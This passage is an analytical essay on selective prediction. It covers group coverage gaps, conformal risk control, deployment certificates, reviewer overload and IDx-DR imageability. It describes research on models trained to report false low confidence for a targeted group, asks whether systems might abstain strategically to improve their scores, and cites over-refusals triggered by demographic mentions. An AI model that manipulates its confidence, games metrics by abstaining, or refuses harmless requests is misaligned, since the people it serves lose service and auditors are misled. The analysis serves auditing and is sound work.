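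Comparing accuracy by group can miss unequal coverage. Suppose a system answers 810 of 900 cases from one group and 10 of 100 from another, with equal accuracy on both. Its overall coverage is 82%, but people in the second group rarely get an answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, show that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Adding random noise to the score can also narrow the coverage gap, but it makes the score worse at identifying errors. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend judging group coverage together with selective risk, and comparing any improvement with what noise alone would achieve.

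Unequal coverage can be warranted if one group's cases are harder, perhaps because its scans are blurrier. Making the system answer the cases it declined in each group can help test this. If it gets 90% of the declined cases right in the group with lower coverage, and the threshold for answering is 75%, the difference in difficulty doesn't justify the abstentions.

### Error limits within groups

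A limit on the overall error rate can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using three small language models and a 10% limit on selective risk. They used labelled science questions to find the loosest confidence threshold at which they could be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Easy, medium and hard questions were equally common in this set, but half of the test questions were hard.

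| Model | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

The researchers had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the failure. When they used a different model's confidence instead, a single threshold still broke the limit in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds.

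Salem and colleagues also designed a stricter version to meet the limit in every group at once. In tests where the mix stayed the same, it removed all violations for Qwen but cut coverage from 85% to 48%. Gemma's coverage fell from 29% to 8%.

These methods control errors among the answers a group receives, but they don't ensure that it receives any. Small groups are at a particular disadvantage, because even if a system makes no errors, an evaluator needs 29 answers for a group to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. Making that claim for five groups at once takes 44 answers for each, if the allowed chance of a mistake is divided equally among them. For groups with fewer than 30 labelled cases, Salem and colleagues apply the threshold of a larger group that contains them, but then the small group has no guarantee of its own.

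### Using uncertainty as an excuse

A company could also make a model's predictions uncertain on purpose. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. It reports that its model is uncertain about them and sends them through a long review that many will abandon, so regulators see few outright rejections.

The researchers showed that this is technically possible by training classifiers to report low confidence for a chosen group while predicting its outcomes just as well. The table gives three of their tests, with calibration errors measured over the whole test set.

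| Group given low confidence | Share of cases | Accuracy on the group, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| White men, in a test of guessing age from photos | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |

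An audit of accuracy would miss the change, but a forced-answer test could reveal it, at least for the loan applicants. Rabanser and colleagues propose auditing the confidence scores themselves. The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes, and the company runs its model on them. The company then proves that the scores came from the model it committed to, and that confidence matches accuracy within a set tolerance in every confidence band. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, so the auditor learns whether the model passed but doesn't see its weights.

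A pass shows that the model's confidence was accurate enough on the auditor's cases. It is weak evidence about groups that are missing from those cases, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the affected group. A band's average can also hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy in a small group. Suppose a band with an average confidence of 60% contains 900 ordinary cases, of which the model gets 60% right, and 100 cases from the affected group, of which it gets 94% right. The gap is 3.4 points for the whole band but 34 for the affected group. Auditors should therefore repeat the calculation for each group they are worried about.

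A model can also be well calibrated and still serve a group badly. If a lender has collected little data on some applicants, the model's low confidence in their cases may be justified, and the lender will pass the audit while sending all of those applicants to review. The auditor would also need evidence that the lender uses the same model, and a reasonable threshold, for real applicants.

Computing time is another obstacle. The researchers estimate that the proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model and 333 seconds for the photo model on a laptop. For 1,000 cases, that is about 7 minutes for the loan model and nearly 4 days for the photo model. Large language models would take far more computation.

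### Evidence of intent

A failed audit doesn't prove that anyone meant to deny service, because models often become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say a failure should lead to further investigation. Their experiments show what a dishonest company could do, but the lender in them is hypothetical. The proofs about scoring rules show when a system gains by abstaining, and the collapsed models show that training can produce excessive abstention, but neither shows that a released system declines questions to improve its score.

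Observations of released systems also do not establish why they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often eight commercial models abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, so most of the difference between models had little to do with whether a correct option was available. Cautious training or a strong reaction to the wording could explain the difference without the models abstaining strategically.

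A group can also lose service without anyone intending it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models' safety behaviour, found that merely mentioning a demographic group can make a model refuse a harmless request. The cause is more likely to be safety training that made models too sensitive to certain words than a wish to exclude the people those words describe.

Stronger evidence of intent would have to come from a company's training records, internal messages or earlier versions of its model. A sudden drop in confidence for one group, with no change in accuracy, would be a good reason to ask for them. The timing of an abstention is weaker evidence. Choe and colleagues cite a US regulator's finding that in 16 incidents Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, handed control back to the driver in the last seconds before a crash. They argue that this artificially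 improved Autopilot's safety figures. That would be true only if the figures left out crashes soon after a handover. A system that recognized the danger too late would also hand back control just before a crash.

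## Using these metrics to decide what may be deployed

A hospital may decide to use a system only if at most 5% of its released answers are wrong. It can only estimate that error rate from a limited number of labelled test cases, and a weak system can pass a small test by luck. The usual deployment rule therefore applies the limit to an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the test results.

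### Certifying a limit on selective risk

The evaluator sorts the labelled cases by confidence and counts the errors among those above a threshold. If the upper bound on selective risk exceeds the limit, they raise the threshold, which lowers coverage, and check again. Once the bound falls below the limit, the evaluator fixes the threshold for deployment.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turns this into a method called selection with guaranteed risk. With m labelled cases, the method tries about log₂ m thresholds, answering more cases after a pass and fewer after a failure. For each threshold, it calculates an exact binomial bound, the error rate at which seeing as few errors as were observed would be very unlikely. Each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck, so the method divides the allowed probability of a mistake equally among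 the thresholds.

One test used a network that got 6.5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, with about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With the error rate limited to 1% at 99.9% confidence, the network answered 78.6% of the second set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. A worse confidence score would have reduced the share of images answered, but the guarantee would still have held.

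The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the future cases to be independent draws from the same source. Jürgens and colleagues used the method to identify molecules from mass spectra, and the error rate on held-out spectra stayed below every limit they tried. But their 17,556 test spectra came from only 2,998 molecules. Spectra of the same molecule aren't independent, so the test contained less information than one with 17,556 independent spectra would.

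### How many cases a certificate takes

Suppose an evaluator has already chosen the threshold and wants 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%. A system with a true risk of 5% gets n answers in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The evaluator therefore needs 59 released answers without an error. If the system answers 20% of cases, collecting those 59 answers takes about 295 labelled cases.

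A good system can easily fail such a short test. The table lists longer tests that give the same confidence while allowing a few errors.

| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Cases needed at 20% coverage | Chance that a system with 1% risk passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 295 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 465 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 620 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 905 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing. A system with a true risk of 5% passes the shortest test about 5% of the time, so a developer who can repeat the test on fresh samples has an even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

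Choosing the threshold on the same data used to certify it also raises the number of error-free answers required. With 510 cases, Geifman and El-Yaniv's method tries 9 thresholds, and each needs 102 error-free answers instead of 59. An evaluator can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another, but has to label both sets. The choice of bound matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but looser bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv mention, would require 600 error-free answers for a single threshold.

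These numbers count answers, so a certificate doesn't set a minimum coverage. A developer whose system answers 1% of cases can still collect 59 answers by labelling about 5,900 cases.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a newer family of methods that limit the expected loss on the next case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the basic version works for losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Generalized risk meets this condition because a stricter threshold can't release more errors. The method adds one imaginary case, counted as an error, to the labelled calibration cases used to set the threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the evaluator can choose the lowest threshold that releases at most 4 errors, since (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 5%.

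This guarantee is weaker than a certificate. It holds on average over all the calibration samples the evaluator might have drawn, so one hospital could end up with a true risk of 2% and another with 8%. The calculation also assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases.

Selective risk doesn't meet the monotonicity condition, because a stricter threshold can remove a correct answer and raise the error rate among the rest. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites the limit as a running total. With a 5% limit, each released error adds 0.95 and each released correct answer subtracts 0.05, so 19 correct answers balance one error. The method releases as many answers as it can while keeping the total at or below zero. This is slightly optimistic, because a few answers that happen to be correct can pull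 the total down at a threshold that is too loose. Angelopoulos shows that the excess risk depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed.

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was only 0.006. Applying it raised accuracy from just below 90% to just above. *Learn then Test* (2021), which uses exact binomial tests and gives a high-probability guarantee, was considerably more conservative on the same photographs.

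The correction matters more when the system answers few cases. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that this kind of slack must be divided by coverage, a step missing from Angelopoulos's bound on selective accuracy. A slack of 0.006 allows 0.6 percentage points of extra selective risk at full coverage and 3 percentage points at 20% coverage. They also give an exact counterexample to an earlier method that answered as many cases as the calibration data seemed to allow.

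Their remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have already shown to be safe, and moves it a limited number of places down the ranking. Suppose that at the starting threshold the system answers 20% of cases with a true risk of 2%, and the risk limit is 5%. With 999 calibration cases, the evaluator can add only about 2 of those cases under the tighter of their two certificates. If the system instead answers 60% of cases at the same risk, the evaluator can add 18. The method is therefore most restrictive for the systems that already abstain most.

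*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) finds that trying more thresholds also increases the excess risk, which grows roughly with √(ln m / n) for m thresholds and n calibration cases. Going from 10 thresholds to 100 raises it by about 40%, while using four times as much calibration data halves it.

### Limits that no threshold can meet

Jiang and colleagues' ceiling on selective accuracy also implies a minimum amount of abstention. If a system is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit on selective risk is α, it must abstain on at least

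(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, as Kotte proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). The system in the running example is wrong on 43% of questions, so a 5% limit forces it to abstain on at least 40%. A perfect ranking would release the 57 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. The real system has to abstain on 80%, and the other 40 points come from its inability to pick out its correct answers.

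The formula explains a contrast in Jürgens and colleagues' results. With a 50% limit on the error rate among answered cases, their system could answer up to 87% of cases when the right molecule only had to be among its first 20 suggestions, but very few when the first suggestion had to be right. Without abstaining, it failed the easier task on about 52% of spectra and the harder one on 87%, so it had to abstain on at least about 5% and 74% of spectra, respectively.

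### When the cases change

A certificate applies to cases like those in the calibration data. Salem and colleagues found that a change in the mix of easy and hard questions can be enough to break a limit. Kotte tested larger changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, which are both sets of factual questions. The models exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. They were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, so even a perfect threshold would have had to withhold at least a third of their answers to meet the limit.

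Kotte also tested a method that adjusts the threshold as errors come in, and it too failed in 14 of the 16 tests. That result is hard to interpret because the published update formula lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more answers. If the software used that formula, the experiment was not a fair test of the method.

A theorem in the same paper gives a better reason for caution. It shows that if a monitor receives outcomes only for released answers, and the cases can change in any way, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee that errors stay within the limit. This is because the monitor has to release some answers before it can detect that they have become unreliable.

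A monitor that also receives the correct result for withheld cases can do better. One such monitor released answers only when it could certify the current risk, and it stayed within the limit on all 16 difficult transfers. Its coverage of 65–97% was measured on easier data, not on those transfers.

Systems that defer to people have an advantage here, because the reviewers' decisions provide outcomes for the withheld cases. A hospital can have the system record a hidden answer for each deferred scan and compare it with the doctor's reading. It still needs to check a random sample of released answers, and small samples are slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the hospital checks 100 released answers a month and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. If the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, each monthly check has only about a 55% chance of catching it. If the rate stays at 5%, about 3% of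 checks will raise a false alarm.

### What happens to deferred cases

The system in the running example can meet a 5% error limit on average by answering only the 20 questions it is most confident about, with 1 expected error. Reviewers must answer the other 80. If they get 10% of those wrong, the whole process produces 1 + 8 = 9 errors. If the 80 deferrals overload them and they get 25% wrong, the total rises to 1 + 20 = 21.

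The next table assumes that reviewers can handle up to 60 cases at their usual error rate and that a larger load raises that rate across all their cases.

| Questions answered by the system | System's errors | Total errors, reviewers always err on 10% | Total errors, reviewers err on 25% above 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 1 | **9** | 21 |
| 40 | 5 | 11 | **11** |
| 60 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
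| 80 | 25 | 27 | 27 |
| 100 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

The strict limit leads to the best result if there are enough reviewers. When reviewers are overloaded, the best system is the one that answers 40 questions, but it fails the gate because its selective risk is 12.5%. Even mild overload can reverse the order. If the reviewers' error rate on 80 cases rises from 10% to 12.5%, both systems lead to 11 errors.

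These reviewer figures are invented, and a real hospital would have to measure its own. It should do so on deferred cases and at the expected workload, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people, and a small trial with rested reviewers won't show how they perform when the queue grows.

### Choosing a better gate

A coverage floor is the most direct way to stop a system from passing by answering very few questions. The system in the running example can't meet both a 5% limit on selective risk and a 40% coverage floor, so it fails. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines these two kinds of requirement in one method, for systems that can return a list of possible answers. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, so the method is also designed to keep the lists short.

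Rejecting a system for falling below a floor isn't always sensible. If the hospital rejects this system, the reviewers have to handle all 100 cases. In the overload scenario, they would then make 25 errors, compared with 21 if a system answered only 20 of the cases. Whether a system meets a floor also depends on the case mix, so a developer can meet it by testing on easier cases.

A limit on total error controls the harm more directly. If the hospital accepts at most 12 errors per 100 cases, the system that answers 40 questions passes even if the reviewers are prone to overload, but the system that answers 20 passes only if they can handle the extra work. The limit has to include the reviewers' errors, because a system that defers everything would meet a limit on generalized risk alone.

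Total error still doesn't count the reviewers' time. The hospital can add a penalty for each deferral, expressed as a fraction of the harm from one error. Without overload, answering 20 questions leads to 9 errors and 80 reviews, and answering 40 leads to 11 errors and 60 reviews. Answering 40 is better if the penalty for a deferral is more than a tenth of the harm from an error, because it avoids 20 reviews and adds 2 errors. Somebody has to choose that penalty, which is the same difficulty as choosing an error penalty in Chow's rule.

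When reviewers handle every deferred case, I would use the limit on total error as the main requirement for deployment and report coverage and selective risk beside it. A minimum coverage requirement is more useful when withheld cases go unanswered, because there are no reviewers' decisions to include in a total. Either requirement needs to be checked again after release, since the cases and the reviewers' workload can change.

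### Unreadable results in medical tests

Medical regulators faced this problem before it arose with language models, because many diagnostic tests can return an unclear result. In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US FDA recommends that developers not discard such results, since this is likely to bias the performance figures. One option it offers is to calculate the figures twice, counting every unclear result first as positive and then as negative, though it notes that this may not suit every test. It also recommends reporting how many unclear results occurred among people with and without the condition.

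IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorized. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in ten primary care offices. They reported sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detected, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system cleared. They also reported imageability, a form of coverage that measures the share of people with a usable reference diagnosis for whom the system gave a result. Imageability was 96.1% (819 of 852).

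The system judged that the other 33 people's images were too poor to read, and 10 of those people had the disease. The table shows how the raw results change depending on how these 33 people are counted.

| Treatment of the 33 unreadable results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as disease | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| Counted as no disease | 83.2% | 89.9% |
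| Counted as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |

The second row is the most relevant if every unreadable result leads to a referral to an eye specialist, and the third is the most relevant if nobody follows up on these results. The last row is the harshest, and the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of a guide to reporting diagnostic studies, gives an example of researchers who counted unclear results that way.

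To meet the trial's goals, sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. The trial's table of endpoints lists no threshold for imageability. The published sensitivity, adjusted for how the researchers recruited participants, was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval that reached down to 81.8%. The estimate therefore met the goal, but a stricter deployment rule that required a certificate, with the lower end of the interval also above 85%, would have rejected the system.

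High imageability also depended on staff effort. About 35% of participants needed at least one repeat attempt, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils. Of the 73 people whose results the researchers couldn't analyse, 48% had clouded lenses or lenses that couldn't be graded, compared with 10% of the others. Forty of the 73 lacked a completed reference diagnosis, so the system wasn't responsible for all of the missing results. Still, a clinic with many older patients or less persistent staff could have lower coverage than the trial.

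A later version of IDx-DR shows why imageability should be reported with accuracy. Innolitics's (2022) summary of the FDA record lists imageability as a primary endpoint, under the name "diagnosability". The developer ran the old and new versions on data from 850 participants in the original trial. The percentages imply the following counts.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.37% (173 of 198) | 87.69% (171 of 195) |
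| Specificity | 89.53% (556 of 621) | 90.07% (553 of 614) |
| Diagnosability | 96.35% (819 of 850) | 95.18% (809 of 850) |
| Correct results | 729 | 724 |
| Wrong results | 90 | 85 |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, although the new version gave 5 fewer correct results, 5 fewer wrong results, and no result to 10 more people. With an error penalty of 1, the two versions have the same net score. A reader who saw only sensitivity and specificity would think the new version was better at recognizing the disease, when it may only have declined a few more cases. These differences are far too small to show that either version is better, but a developer could produce a larger rise in both metrics by declining more cases.

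Reports on other retinal systems also include imageability. According to Innolitics (2020), a trial of Eyenuk's system with 655 participants reported imageability of at least 96.5% alongside sensitivity and specificity. Publishing this figure lets a regulator notice a drop, but doesn't by itself stop a system with low coverage from passing.

### "Inconclusive" in firearm examination

Firearm examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can report a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Studies of their accuracy use samples from known guns, and there is a long-running dispute over how to count the inconclusive results.

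Suppose examiners compare 300 pairs that came from different guns. They wrongly report 3 matches, correctly exclude 197 pairs and call 100 inconclusive. Their error rate is 1% if inconclusive results count as acceptable answers, 1.5% if the researchers leave them out, and 34% if they count as errors.

Critics point out that every pair in such a study has a known answer, so examiners who know they are being tested can avoid errors by calling difficult pairs inconclusive. A court that hears the 1% figure may then overestimate how reliably examiners decide difficult cases. An inconclusive result can also hurt a defendant if the marks were clear enough to exclude their gun.

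Defenders reply that some bullets carry too few marks for any examiner to tell whether a particular gun fired them, even though the researchers know the answer. "Inconclusive" is then an accurate report of the evidence. Counting it as an error would push examiners to guess, and a wrong match could help convict an innocent person.

Both sides have a point, because "inconclusive" covers pairs that nobody could decide as well as pairs that a competent examiner should have decided. A single error rate can't separate them. Researchers could ask a second group of examiners, who don't know the first group's conclusions, whether each pair has enough marks for a decision. They could also ask the first group for a best guess after every inconclusive result, as in a forced-answer test. The critics' other concern is that examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested, and mixing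 test samples into ordinary casework without telling them would help with that.
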